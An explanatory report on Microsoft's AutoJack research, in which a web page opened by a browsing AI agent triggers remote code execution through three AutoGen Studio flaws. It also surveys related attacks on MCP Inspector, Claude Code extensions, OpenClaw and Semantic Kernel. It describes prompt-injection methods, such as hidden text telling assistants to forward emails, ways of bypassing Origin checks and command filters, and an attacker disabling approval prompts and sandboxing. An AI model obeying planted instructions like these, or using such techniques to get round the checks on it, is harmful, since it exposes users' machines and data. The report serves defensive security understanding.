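# AutoJack, Microsoft's June 2026 warning about AI agents that open untrusted websites

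## What AutoJack is, and the background needed to follow it

AutoJack is Microsoft's name for a way of taking over a computer through an AI agent that browses the web. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, such as by opening pages, reading files and running programs. On 18 June 2026, Shaked Ilan and Microsoft's Defender security research team described how a single web page, once such an agent opened it, could start a program of the attacker's choice on the agent's computer. Security researchers call this remote code execution. The attack used three flaws in AutoGen Studio, a free Microsoft tool for trying out designs for agents. Microsoft published a proof of concept, which is a harmless demonstration that an attack works under stated conditions. The researchers ran it on a single workstation and used it to launch the Windows calculator. The maintainers of AutoGen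 Studio had already fixed the code.

Some of the press coverage sounded more alarming. *Microsoft warns AI agents are being 'AutoJack'-ed by browsing untrusted websites* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described the attack in the present tense, as though it were under way, and its summary line credited Microsoft with a timely fix. The Hacker News (2026) described the work as research, not an active campaign, and said no exploitation had been reported. An ordinary installation from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where most users get Python software, never contained the flawed code. The Hacker News did find the code on PyPI in two pre-releases, which are test builds that the installer skips unless the user asks for them.

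### AutoGen and AutoGen Studio

AutoGen is Microsoft Research's open-source framework for building teams of agents that split a task between them. To set up a team in code, a developer has to specify many details, such as which model each agent uses, which tools it has, in what order the agents take turns and when they stop. AutoGen Studio adds a graphical interface, where the user drags models, tools and agents together, gives the team a task in a "playground" and watches the messages between the agents. *AutoGen Studio* (Dibia, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 200,000 installations of the tool in its first five months. VentureBeat later reported that AutoGen would get bug fixes and security patches but no new features, while Microsoft continued development on a successor, Microsoft Agent Framework.

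Dibia and colleagues, who built the Studio, wrote that it was not ready for production and did not focus on authentication (checking who is making a request) or the other security measures that a deployed product needs. Microsoft's documentation, *AutoGen Studio*, also labels it a "research prototype" and advises developers to add their own security when they build real applications on AutoGen. Microsoft's security researchers therefore treat each of the three flaws as a reasonable shortcut for a prototype. That seems fair, but the warnings mostly concern deploying the Studio for other people to use. AutoJack worked in the setting the Studio was made for, where a developer tries out an agent on their own machine.

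### How an agent opens a web page

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it browse, developers wrap it in a program that picks out requests in an agreed format, such as "open this address", and passes them to a web browser. The browser downloads and assembles the page, and the program returns the page's text, or a picture of it, to the model, which then writes either an answer or its next request. An agent that opens web pages this way is called a browsing agent. Its browser is usually headless, meaning that it works like an ordinary browser but doesn't show a window on a screen. The front page of Microsoft's *AutoGen* project has an example in which an agent must find out how many people have contributed to AutoGen's code. The agent opens the project's page and looks, much as a person would.

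Most web pages contain scripts as well as text and pictures. Scripts are small programs that the browser runs when the page arrives, and they do things like open menus, move maps and load new messages. This means that browsers regularly run programs written by strangers, which people can accept because browsers limit what scripts may touch. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) explains that browsers generally keep content from different origins (roughly, different sites) apart, so that the operator of a malicious site cannot interfere with an honest one. For example, a script on a recipe site cannot read a bank statement open in another tab.

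A headless browser also runs a page's scripts on the agent's computer, and they can finish before the model receives any of the page.

### Localhost, and why developers trust it

A server is a program that waits for requests and responds to them. Most of the servers people use are far away, but a server can also run on the user's own computer. Localhost is the address a computer uses to reach services running on itself. Programmers also call it loopback, because the traffic stays inside the machine. AutoGen Studio looks like a website but runs on the user's own computer. According to its package page on PyPI, Microsoft's *AutoGen Studio*, the user starts the tool with one command and then opens it in an ordinary browser at a localhost address.

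Developers tend to trust requests sent to a loopback address, which is reasonable up to a point. Only programs already running on the same computer can send anything directly to that address, and presumably the computer's owner started them. A password would add inconvenience with no obvious benefit, so many developer tools don't require one.

The flaw in this reasoning is the browser, which the owner runs on their own machine but which runs scripts written by strangers. When one of those scripts sends a request to localhost, the request comes from inside the computer even though an outsider wrote the script. When a person browses, the risk depends on which pages they visit. A browsing agent visits pages on someone's behalf, often following links that nobody has checked. Microsoft concluded that localhost "stops being a trust boundary" once an agent on the machine can both browse the open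 web and communicate with powerful local services. A trust boundary is the point at which a program should start checking who is connecting to it.

### WebSockets and the Origin check

In ordinary web traffic, the browser sends a request, the server sends a response, and the exchange ends. This works well for a news article but is clumsy for a chat, where new messages may arrive at any moment. A WebSocket is a lasting connection between a web page or program and a server that lets either side send data whenever it needs to. *The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011), the standard for these connections, mentions games, stock tickers and shared editing as uses. Dibia and colleagues describe how AutoGen Studio has used WebSockets to show agents' messages while the agents are still working.

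A script can try to open a WebSocket to a server other than the one its page came from, and it is up to that server to refuse. To let the server do so, the browser adds a header (a labelled line of information) called "Origin" to the opening request, giving the name of the site the script came from. The server's test of this header is the Origin check. Suppose a script from a gossip site tries to connect to a bank. The bank's server does not find the gossip site's name on its allowlist (a list of the only things a program will accept), so it refuses the connection.

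Fette and Melnikov say the check protects only against scripts inside a browser, because any other program can write whatever it likes in the header. The check also identifies a site, not a person, so a server that needs to know who is connecting has to ask for a password or other credential.

Part of Microsoft's account of AutoJack is hard to reconcile with the standard. AutoGen Studio accepted connections only if the header pointed to localhost. The researchers write that this check would stop a person's browser on a hostile site, but that anything an agent's browser loads "inherits the localhost identity" and so passes. Under the standard, the header depends on where the script came from, not where the browser is running. Both browsers would therefore send the same header from the same hostile page, and the researchers' explanation doesn't resolve this discrepancy.

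### The Model Context Protocol

The connection that AutoJack abused was part of a feature for plugging in tools. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. With MCP, developers don't have to write a new connector for every pairing of application and tool. It had become the de facto standard by the time the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance that names AutoGen Studio as an example of a product that uses it.

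In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a "server" is any program that supplies tools or data to an AI application, whether it runs on the user's own computer or elsewhere. The protocol's *Architecture overview* gives an example of each. Claude Desktop launches an MCP server on the user's computer to get access to the user's files. Sentry, a company whose service tracks software errors, runs its MCP server on its own platform.

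An application launches a local MCP server by running a command, so the server's settings include the name of a program to start. An application that accepts these settings from anyone, with no allowlist of programs, will start any program they name, even one unrelated to MCP. The browsing agent in the AutoGen example gets its headless browser through a local MCP server, and Microsoft adds a warning to connect only to trusted servers, because MCP servers may run commands on the user's machine.

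A program's control plane is the part that accepts commands to configure it or start things, as distinct from the part that handles ordinary data. In AutoGen Studio, a question typed to an agent is ordinary data, while a request to start an MCP server goes to the control plane. Anyone who can send that request without authenticating, and choose which program it starts, has remote code execution with the permissions of whoever launched the Studio. On a developer's laptop, those permissions usually cover source code, saved passwords and access to company systems. MCP does not require authentication for such requests. The NSA points out that the protocol lets each implementer decide whether to tie a session to an identity, and that many implementations omit authentication entirely.

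### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority, because an outsider led it to do so. A hotel porter with a key to every room can be used in the same way. Suppose a guest asks the porter to deliver a parcel to another guest's room, and the porter unlocks the door and leaves the parcel on the bed. The porter has done an ordinary part of the job, but the guest has put a parcel in a room they had no right to enter, without ever touching the key.

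The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file to receive the notes, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

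Hardy finds the obvious fixes inadequate. Blocking that one file name would leave the other sensitive files in the folder exposed, and blocking the whole folder would stop people with a legitimate reason to write there. He argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to specify which one it was using when it opened a file. He prefers to have customers pass the compiler a "capability", a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A customer with no right to the billing file would have had no such token to pass.

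Microsoft describes the browsing agent as the confused deputy in AutoJack. The name comes from the way the attacker "carjacks" the agent and uses it to cross the localhost boundary. AutoGen Studio fits Hardy's description at least as well, because it had the developer's permission to start programs and used it for a web page written by someone who had no such permission.

### Persuading the model, or running a script in its browser

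A web page can do harm through an agent by manipulating its model. Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. It is indirect when someone has planted the text in a page or document that the model will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to compare hotel prices, and one hotel's page might contain white text on a white background telling AI assistants to forward the user's recent emails to a certain address. A person would not see the text, but the model receives it along with the prices and may follow it if the agent has an email tool. The attack works only if the model follows the instruction, and the damage is limited to what the agent's tools can do.

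A page can also do harm with a script, without influencing the model's decisions. The script runs in the agent's browser like any other page script and can send requests to whatever that browser can reach. The model may get no sign that this has happened. AutoJack's last step was a script. Microsoft says that in the demonstration, AutoGen Studio itself started the calculator, while the agent was following its instruction to open and summarise a page.

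Prompt injection can still be one way to bring the agent to the hostile page. Microsoft also mentions simpler ways, such as a comment planted on a legitimate news site, and a user typing the attacker's address into an application or asking the agent to summarise the page. The Hacker News adds that once the agent has loaded the page, the attack needs no credentials and no further action from the user.

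Microsoft's Prompt Shields filter looks for prompt injection in the material a model receives. It can catch planted text that steers an agent towards a hostile page, but Microsoft's researchers acknowledge that it does not intercept the script that runs once the page is open. Even a model that ignored every planted instruction would not have stopped AutoJack if the user had asked it to summarise a hostile page.

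## Earlier attacks from web pages on services running on the same computer, up to May 2026

Web pages could reach programs on their visitors' computers long before browsing agents existed. Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, gives examples that don't involve AI. eBay's site scanned visitors' machines for open ports, the numbered connection points where programs wait for connections. In 2025, researchers showed that Meta and Yandex had used localhost to track people between websites and apps. Lumelsky, who works for the security company Oligo, also describes a browser flaw that he says is 19 years old. Some browsers mishandled one special address, which let pages contact services on the user's own machine. Oligo publicized the flaw in 2024, and a year later Firefox and Chromium (the open-source base of Chrome and Edge) still had it.

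AI tools made this kind of access more dangerous. By 2025 many developers were running local services that could start programs, read files or send messages on request, often without requiring a password. Researchers found ways to reach several of these services from an ordinary web page. In each case a person's browser opened the page, whereas in AutoJack an agent did.

### Cross-site WebSocket hijacking and DNS rebinding

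Under the browser's same-origin policy, a script from one site cannot read another site's responses unless the other site's server permits it. WebSockets are an exception. *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) explains that the browser includes an Origin header in the opening request but leaves the server to decide whether to accept the connection, and that most WebSocket servers never check the header. When a server doesn't check it, a script on any page the user visits can exchange messages with a program on the user's own machine. Security researchers call this cross-site WebSocket hijacking. The page can do whatever the program allows a connected user to do, usually without any sign on the screen. By February 2026, browsers had only begun to restrict such connections.

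Checking the Origin header became the usual fix because it takes little effort to add and legitimate users never notice it. A script cannot forge the header because the browser writes it, and a local tool with a web interface usually needs only localhost addresses on its allowlist. Microsoft calls this check the conventional defence against cross-site WebSocket hijacking.

DNS rebinding is another way around the same-origin policy. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a site's name into a computer's numerical address. Browsers tell sites apart by name but connect to the address, and a name's owner can change its address at any time. In the attack described by Tenable, a security company, a script on a malicious page connects to a name that the attacker owns. The attacker then changes the DNS record so that the name leads to the visitor's own machine. When the script reconnects, it reaches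 a local service, and the browser lets it read the responses because the name is still the same. Tenable notes that success depends on the visitor's browser and operating system.

A server can defend against rebinding attacks by checking the Host header, which contains the site name the browser used for the request. In a rebinding attack this is still the attacker's name, so a local service that expects "localhost" can refuse the request. Programs other than browsers have a similar problem. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that software may look up a name, find that it points to a safe address, and then connect after the attacker has changed the address.

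### MCP Inspector

MCP Inspector is a free Anthropic tool for testing MCP servers. The developer opens a web interface in a browser, and a second program, the proxy, starts the MCP server and passes messages to it. Tenable found that the proxy would start any program named in a request. The proxy required no authentication, and its default settings allowed any site to send it requests through the browser. An attacker could therefore take control of a developer's computer if the developer visited a malicious page while the Inspector was running.

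The page could do this with an ordinary request instead of a WebSocket, because the request itself caused the harm and the page didn't need to read the response. Security researchers call this cross-site request forgery. The proxy also listened for connections from other machines, so an attacker on the same network could attack it without using a web page.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-49596 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Its severity score is 9.4 out of 10, and scores of 9 or above count as critical. More than one team seems to have found it independently. Oligo reported it to Anthropic on 18 April 2025 and learned that another researcher had reported it on 26 March. Tenable also says it discovered the flaw, and complains that some of the publicity did not credit the company.

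Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1. The Inspector now creates a secret token, and the proxy rejects any request without it. The proxy also listens only on localhost and accepts requests from web pages only if they come from the Inspector's own interface. A similar token would probably have stopped AutoJack too, because a hostile page would not have had it.

Lumelsky found copies of the Inspector that anyone on the internet could reach, and warned that they were at immediate risk. Neither Oligo nor Tenable reported an actual attack. Many people were probably at risk, though, as developers were downloading the tool more than 38,000 times a week.

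### The Claude Code editor extensions

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which developers run from a terminal (a window for typed commands). Extensions connect it to code editors such as Visual Studio Code, so the agent can see which files are open and which lines the developer has selected. The extensions did this by starting a WebSocket server on localhost that accepted any connection.

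Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) explains that a script could find the extension's server by trying ports until one responded, even though the extension chose a different port each time. Datadog's researchers built a demonstration in which a web page found the server and read a file from the developer's machine. They also note that an attacker could reach many people at once by putting such a script in an advertisement.

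Accounts of the severity differ slightly. Datadog calls the flaw critical and says it could have let a page run commands. Its severity score was 8.8, which is high but not critical. According to Anthropic's advisory, as reproduced in OSV's *Claude Code Improper Authorization via websocket connections from arbitrary origins* (2025), a page could read any file through Visual Studio Code and similar editors. It could run code only if the developer had a Jupyter notebook (a document that mixes text with runnable code) open and accepted a malicious prompt. In JetBrains editors, a page could see little more than the names of open files, the developer's selections and a list of syntax errors. The advisory seems the better guide to what an attacker could have done, but reading any file is still serious because developers often keep passwords and access keys in files.

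Anthropic released the fix on 13 June 2025 and published the advisory ten days later. According to Datadog, Anthropic also fixed the Inspector on 13 June. The extension now keeps a token in a file on the developer's machine, and Claude Code reads the token and presents it when it connects. A web page cannot read that file. The extensions update themselves, and Anthropic removed the flawed versions from the extension stores. Neither the advisory nor Datadog mentions any attack.

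The advisory lists the flaw under missing Origin validation in WebSockets, the same category Microsoft later gave the first of AutoJack's three weaknesses. The Claude Code extension's server had no Origin check, however, while AutoGen Studio's had one that Microsoft found inadequate for an agent.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, created by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their messages, calendars and files. It went from 9,000 to more than 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub in five days. Its central program, the gateway, accepts WebSocket connections on localhost and passes instructions to the agent and any connected devices. Two teams of researchers took control of it from a web page within a month.

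depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) came first, on 1 February. The security company's automated code analysis had noticed that OpenClaw's web dashboard would accept the address of a new gateway from a link. The dashboard connected to that address immediately, without asking the user, and sent along the user's access token. A malicious link could thus deliver the token to an attacker.

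A stolen token alone would not have let an attacker into most users' gateways, because these accepted connections only from the user's own computer. But a depthfirst researcher found that the gateway didn't check the Origin header, so a script on a malicious page could connect from inside the victim's browser and log in with the stolen token. The researcher then used the gateway's settings to turn off the prompts that ask the user to approve risky commands. He could also make commands run directly on the computer instead of in the sealed-off environment that some users had set up. OpenClaw's safeguards were meant to contain a misbehaving agent, and they didn't protect against someone who could change the settings.

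According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the flaw scored 8.8 for severity and was fixed in version 2026.1.29. The dashboard now asks the user before it connects to a new gateway. depthfirst learned that someone else had reported the same bug. depthfirst describes only its own demonstration, and according to OpenCVE (2026), the flaw was not in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Its absence is fairly weak evidence that attackers had not used the flaw, since the catalogue covers only confirmed cases.

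Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) followed on 26 February with an attack that didn't need a stolen token. Luz, who leads the company's research, traced it to three decisions about local connections:

- The gateway checked the Origin header only for clients that said they were the dashboard or the web chat. Other clients, such as the command-line tool, do not run in a browser, so the developers had seen no need to check them. But each client stated its own type, and a script on a web page could claim to be the command-line tool.
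- When a new device connected from elsewhere, the user had to approve it. The gateway approved devices on the same machine automatically.
- The gateway limited the number of password guesses, but not for connections from the same machine.

The last of these let a web page guess the password. In Oasis's laboratory, a script made more than 300 attempts a second, enough to try 100 common passwords in under a second and a list of 100,000 in about five minutes. This works against passwords that people choose themselves, but not against the long random token that OpenClaw offered as an alternative.

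Luz describes the underlying mistake as a clash between two ideas of where a connection comes from: on the web, the site that supplied the script, and at the network level, the machine that made the connection. A browser showing a malicious page is on the same machine as the user's own tools. In his account, the browser named the malicious site in the Origin header, as the WebSocket standard requires, but the gateway ignored the header.

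OpenClaw's volunteers rated the flaw as high severity and released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours. Without a first-hand report, there is little reason to believe that criminals used the attack, which became known as ClawJacked. Oasis Security, which found the flaw, reports only its own demonstration. OECD's *Critical OpenClaw AI Vulnerability Allows Malicious Websites to Hijack Local AI Agents* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, states that attackers exploited the flaw, but its summary is labelled as AI-generated. The summary may have combined ClawJacked with another story from that month, when criminals attacked OpenClaw users through more than 1,000 malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace.

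In both OpenClaw attacks, the attacker got in through a person's browser and gained control of the agent. Oasis points out that an attacker who controlled the gateway could tell the agent to search the victim's work messages for access keys, or to run commands on connected devices. Intruders once had to find such keys and devices by hand.

### The dispute over MCP starting local programs

MCP Inspector could run any program because starting local programs is part of how MCP works. In April 2026 the security company OX Security argued that this was a flaw in MCP itself. Its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* is about the official software kits that developers use to add MCP to their products. Each kit starts whatever program the product's settings name, without checking that it is an MCP server. If someone puts a harmful command in those settings, the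 kit runs it before returning an error.

OX's researchers found several ways for outsiders to get a command into those settings. Some products had web interfaces that let anyone enter one without logging in. Others tried to filter commands, but the researchers got past the filters. In the code editor Windsurf, a prompt injection could change the settings and run a program without any action by the user. The researchers also submitted a harmless test entry to eleven public directories of MCP servers, and nine accepted it. The researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms and made more than 30 reports to the developers of affected products. They published a list of ten products and marked three as patched.

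The 150 million in OX's title counts downloads, including repeated downloads by the same people, so it is a poor measure of how many products give outsiders access to their settings. The 200,000 in the title is OX's own upper estimate of vulnerable installations. OX counted about 7,000 servers that anyone on the internet could reach.

OX asked Anthropic to change the kits, for example by having them start only programs on an allowlist. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". By OX's account, Anthropic considers the way the kits start programs a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking what goes into the settings. Anthropic was no longer the standard's sole owner by then because it had given MCP to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, as Tom's Hardware notes. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes a similar position, explaining that a local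 MCP server may have the same privileges as the application that starts it and that the connection between them "is not a sandbox". The policy covers what a developer can expect once a program is running, while OX's complaint is about who gets to choose the program.

Hirschberg (2026), whose company also sells security products, gives the fullest defence of the design in *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"*. He accepts that OX's research is real and that the individual products had bugs, but points out that developers' tools have run commands from settings files for years. Jupyter has used a file of almost the same design since about 2015, and the package manager npm and the editor Visual Studio Code do something similar. In his view, a settings file that starts programs is working as it should, and there is a flaw only when an untrusted person can write to it. He suspects that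 OX singled out MCP because Anthropic attracts news coverage.

He thinks it more useful to ask what checks a settings file must pass before it can run a command. The best arrangement he found is in direnv, a tool that asks the user to approve a file and asks again whenever the file changes. Some applications that use MCP, such as Claude Desktop, ask for approval once per server, which he ranks in the middle. He ranks lowest a Visual Studio Code feature that can run a command as soon as someone opens a folder. The version of AutoGen Studio that AutoJack attacked took its settings from the connection itself, and nobody had to approve them.

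OX's researchers responded to arguments of this kind in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, saying that "developers are not security engineers" and that it is unrealistic to expect tens of thousands of them to find and fix the same problem separately. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* says that a company can patch one product today and meet the same default in the next MCP server it sets up tomorrow. A proposal within the Model Context Protocol project also gives OX some support. It describes applications that install a local server with one click and run the commands inside it without showing them to the user, and it acknowledges that the specification did not address this.

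AutoJack partly supports each side. AutoGen Studio passed a stranger's choice of program to the code that starts MCP servers, which is the mistake Anthropic expects developers to avoid. But Microsoft's own developers made that mistake, and an allowlist built into the kit could have stopped the calculator from opening. An allowlist would still have been an incomplete defense. One of the products in OX's list already had one, and the researchers got past it with npx, a common tool that downloads and runs other people's programs. Blocking npx would break the many MCP servers that start through it, but allowing it would let almost any program run.

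Hirschberg does think that agents have weakened the assumption behind all these settings files, that a person looks at them before a tool acts on them. A programming agent can now write or edit such a file in seconds, possibly following instructions on a web page. He concludes that every tool of this kind needs stronger protection. His position is fairly close to OX's, except that he would not start with MCP.

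### Semantic Kernel

Microsoft began its research series on agent frameworks on 7 May 2026, six weeks before AutoJack. Microsoft (2026) described two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. With either flaw, an attacker who could influence what the model read could also run programs on the agent's computer.

The first, CVE-2026-26030, was in a search feature of the Python version. The researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called the search tool and supplied the word "Paris". The framework inserted that word into a short piece of code and ran it to filter its list of hotels. A model under an attacker's influence could supply more code instead of a city name, and the framework would run that too.

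Semantic Kernel's developers had seen this danger and written a filter that rejected a list of forbidden terms. The researchers bypassed it with terms that weren't on the list and opened the calculator with a single prompt. The developers fixed this in version 1.39.4, mainly by using an allowlist of harmless operations such as comparisons and arithmetic. This seems much safer, because Python offers many ways to express a forbidden operation.

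The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, was in the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, which is for languages such as C#. Semantic Kernel lets an agent run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment in Microsoft's cloud. A helper function copies files from the sandbox to the computer running the agent. Only the developer's own code was supposed to use it, but someone had accidentally marked it as a tool for the model. Nothing restricted where the copied file could go, so an attacker could have the model write a harmful program in the sandbox and copy it to a folder whose contents Windows runs when the user next signs in. In version 1.71.0, the developers took the tool away from the model and added a check on the destination for developers who call the function themselves.

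Both flaws are rated critical. CraftedSignal's *AI Agent Frameworks Vulnerable to RCE via Prompt Injection* (2026) gives each a score of 9.9, and Action1's *CVE-2026-25592* gives the second a 10. Microsoft reported no attacks, and according to CraftedSignal, neither flaw is in the US catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Microsoft still advised users to look for signs of an earlier break-in, since an update does not undo one. Attackers could have known about at least the first flaw before the full explanation came out, because Microsoft (2026) had published a record of it two months earlier, on 10 March.

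The researchers' main conclusion was that the model had worked as intended in both cases, turning language into tool requests, and that the fault lay in software that trusted those requests. They advise developers to treat anything a model can send to a tool as though an attacker had written it. That advice would not have been enough against AutoJack, because the harmful request never passed through the model. An attacker using the Semantic Kernel flaws had to get the model to make a particular request, so the attack would have failed if the model had not followed the instruction.

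| Case | Entry point | What the software trusted | Was an agent needed? | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Inspector, 2025 | Page in a person's browser | Any request that reached the proxy | No | Run any program |
| Claude Code extensions, 2025 | Page in a person's browser | Any connection to the local server | No | Read files; run code in limited situations |
| OpenClaw, 1 February 2026 | Link or page in a person's browser | A gateway address in a link, and connections from any site | Only as the target | Run any command |
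| OpenClaw, 26 February 2026 | Page in a person's browser | Connections from the same computer | Only as the target | Control the assistant and connected devices |
| Semantic Kernel, May 2026 | Text that the model read | What the model sent to its tools | Yes, to call a tool | Run programs; write files |
| AutoJack, June 2026 | Page in an agent's browser | Local connections, and the program they named | Yes, to open the page | Run any program |

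## The three flaws in AutoGen Studio and their repair, July 2025 to March 2026

The feature that AutoJack attacked was probably added to AutoGen Studio in July 2025, about a month after Anthropic fixed a similar flaw in MCP Inspector. Both tools let a developer start an MCP server from a web interface, and both would start any program specified in a request. AutoGen Studio had more protection than the unpatched Inspector because it checked the Origin header and had an optional login. But Microsoft's researchers reported that a page in an agent's browser could pass the Origin check, and that the login did not cover the MCP feature.

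### When the flawed code was in the Studio

Microsoft does not say when the MCP feature was added, only that developers were exposed if they built the Studio from its source code after the addition and before the repair. The feature existed by 23 July 2025. The Hacker News found the MCP connection in the pre-release 0.4.3.dev2, which came out that day according to *autogenstudio*, a page of download statistics on pepy.tech.

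The public history of the code suggests a slightly earlier date. On 4 August 2025, the latest change to the server code in the main branch (the current shared version) of Dibia and colleagues' project was dated 16 July and titled "Update AGS (Support Workbenches ++)". If the pre-release of 23 July came from the main branch, the MCP feature was therefore there by 16 July.

That change is also the most likely way the feature entered the code. AutoGen's *What's New*, the release notes for version 0.7.0, lists the change alongside an upgrade of MCP and an expansion of the "MCP Workbench" (a workbench is a set of tools that an agent uses together). This is an inference from titles and dates, and the feature could be older, since an earlier pre-release, 0.4.3.dev1, also contained it.

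The July change lists as a co-author Copilot Autofix, a GitHub tool that uses AI to suggest fixes for security warnings, so the change went through at least some automated checking. If the change introduced the flaws, they remained after that checking.

AutoGen's log shows that Victor Dibia, one of the Studio's creators, made the repair on 11 March 2026, in commit b047730. The Hacker News links it to pull request 7362 (a pull request is a proposal to add a change to the main branch). By then, the flawed code had been in the main branch for at least seven and a half months. Before the repair, the branch had received no changes since 4 October 2025, which fits VentureBeat's report that the project would get only bug fixes and security patches.

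Developers can't use the version number to tell whether their copy has the repair. Microsoft notes that the repaired main branch is at version 0.7.2, but the project has had that number since 6 August 2025, seven months before the repair. A flawed copy from autumn 2025 therefore has the same number as a repaired copy from the following spring. The only reliable sign of the repair is the March commit.

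### The connection check

Microsoft classifies the flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the kinds of mistakes programmers make. A CVE number, by contrast, identifies a particular flaw in a particular product. The flaw in the connection check falls under CWE-1385, missing Origin validation in WebSockets.

The Studio accepted a WebSocket connection to its MCP feature only if the Origin header named localhost. Its developers assumed that such a connection came from the Studio's own interface, which users open at a localhost address. The assumption was reasonable, and Anthropic's repair of MCP Inspector relied partly on a similar check. Microsoft calls the Studio's check the right control when a person opens a hostile page in a browser tab.

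Microsoft says the check failed because a browsing agent runs on the developer's machine, so whatever the agent loads counts as local.

### The unclear step in Microsoft's explanation

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the WebSocket standard, under which the Origin header depends on the site a script came from, not the machine it runs on. Neither of Microsoft's two descriptions of the step resolves this difficulty.

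Microsoft writes that the origin of a script in an agent's browser is "whatever the agent navigated to", which agrees with the WebSocket standard. But the agent in the attack had navigated to the attacker's page, so the header should have named the attacker's site and the Studio should have refused the connection. Microsoft later says the header was acceptable in the demonstration because the browser was on the same machine. Yet it also says the check would stop a person's browser, which is on the same machine too.

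The explanation makes more sense for agents that don't use a browser. Microsoft's list of risky tools includes tools that run code, which can open connections directly and put any name in the header. But the demonstration used a headless browser and a script on a web page.

Microsoft had not clarified the point by 19 August, when the passage was still word for word what it had published in June. The Hacker News repeats the explanation, writing that an agent on the same machine "is localhost", but does not say what the header contained. The calculator opened in Microsoft's demonstration, so the connection evidently got through in that setup, but the published explanation does not make clear how.

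Microsoft's account doesn't make clear whether Origin checks generally fail when an agent controls the browser, or whether the result depended on something particular to Microsoft's setup, in which case the checks may work elsewhere. The difference matters most to people who build other local tools, because a general failure would put many services that depend on these checks at risk. Microsoft's advice to require authentication as well is sound in both cases, since a token or password does not depend on where a page came from.

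### The login check

AutoGen Studio had an optional login before it had the MCP feature. Dibia proposed the login on GitHub in *Enable Auth in AGS* (victordibia, 2025), and it was merged into the main branch on 14 March 2025. He described it as an experimental way to give several users personalized versions of the Studio. He did not list keeping out hostile web pages as a reason. The login was off by default and at first worked only with GitHub accounts. Microsoft's researchers later found two more sign-in options, Microsoft's MSAL and Google's Firebase.

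When login was turned on, the Studio gave each user a token after they signed in. Middleware, the code that handles requests before they reach the rest of the program, then checked for the token. This worked for ordinary requests, but the kind of middleware the Studio used cannot control the opening of a WebSocket in the same way. The developers therefore configured it to skip WebSocket connections, including those for MCP. Each connection's handler, the code that deals with it once it arrives, was supposed to check the token instead.

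The middleware let MCP connections through because the MCP handler was supposed to check them. Microsoft considers that plan reasonable, but the handler accepted the connections without checking them. Microsoft classifies this flaw as CWE-306, missing authentication for a critical function.

Turning on a login therefore did not protect the MCP feature. Microsoft compared the settings and found that all three login systems protected the Studio's ordinary functions but left the MCP connection open. A developer would have had little reason to suspect this. Microsoft's *Experimental Features*, part of the Studio's documentation, says that a login protects every endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests) except the ones used for logging in, and that WebSocket connections need a token.

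Leaving the token check out of the MCP handler looks more like an oversight than a reasonable shortcut for a prototype, which is how Microsoft's researchers describe each of AutoJack's flaws. The developers had already decided that WebSocket connections should require a token, and the documentation said that one was required.

Microsoft's post is also inconsistent about where this flaw existed. It attributes the exemption for MCP connections to the PyPI version, but later says a search of the current PyPI release found no trace of those connections.

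### The program launcher

The most dangerous flaw was that the MCP handler, after accepting a connection, started whatever program the connection request named. Microsoft classifies this as CWE-78, a category for commands that a program passes to the operating system without making them safe. Such flaws often let an attacker add a command to a harmless one, but in AutoGen Studio the attacker could supply the whole command.

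Microsoft does not say why AutoGen Studio let users name any program to start as a local MCP server, but the feature's purpose suggests a reason. A local MCP server is an ordinary program, and different servers start in different ways. The Studio is a prototyping tool, meant for trying out new servers, so a fixed list of approved programs would have been inconvenient. Users could already run any program on their own computers, so letting them name one in the Studio gave them no new power.

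This reasoning holds only if the settings come from the developer. In AutoGen Studio they came with the request to open a connection, so anyone who could open one could also choose the program. The handler never checked that the program was an MCP server. Microsoft notes that it would accept the Windows calculator, which cannot communicate through MCP, and command shells, which can carry out almost any instruction the user's account allows. Checking whether the program responded like an MCP server would have come too late, because it would already have been running.

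The Hacker News inspected the code in the two pre-releases and found that the handler took the program's name directly from the request and did not authenticate the caller. These findings are separate evidence for Microsoft's description of the launcher and the missing login check. The Hacker News reports no test of how the agent's browser passed the Origin header check, so it doesn't corroborate that part of Microsoft's account.

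### Why the flaws were dangerous together

Each flaw would have done much less harm alone. A launcher that accepts any program poses little danger if only the developer can use it, which is essentially how Hirschberg defends settings files that start programs. The missing login check would have mattered less if the Studio had refused connections from unfamiliar sites. A hostile page that passed the Origin check could have done little if the Studio had required a token or started only approved programs.

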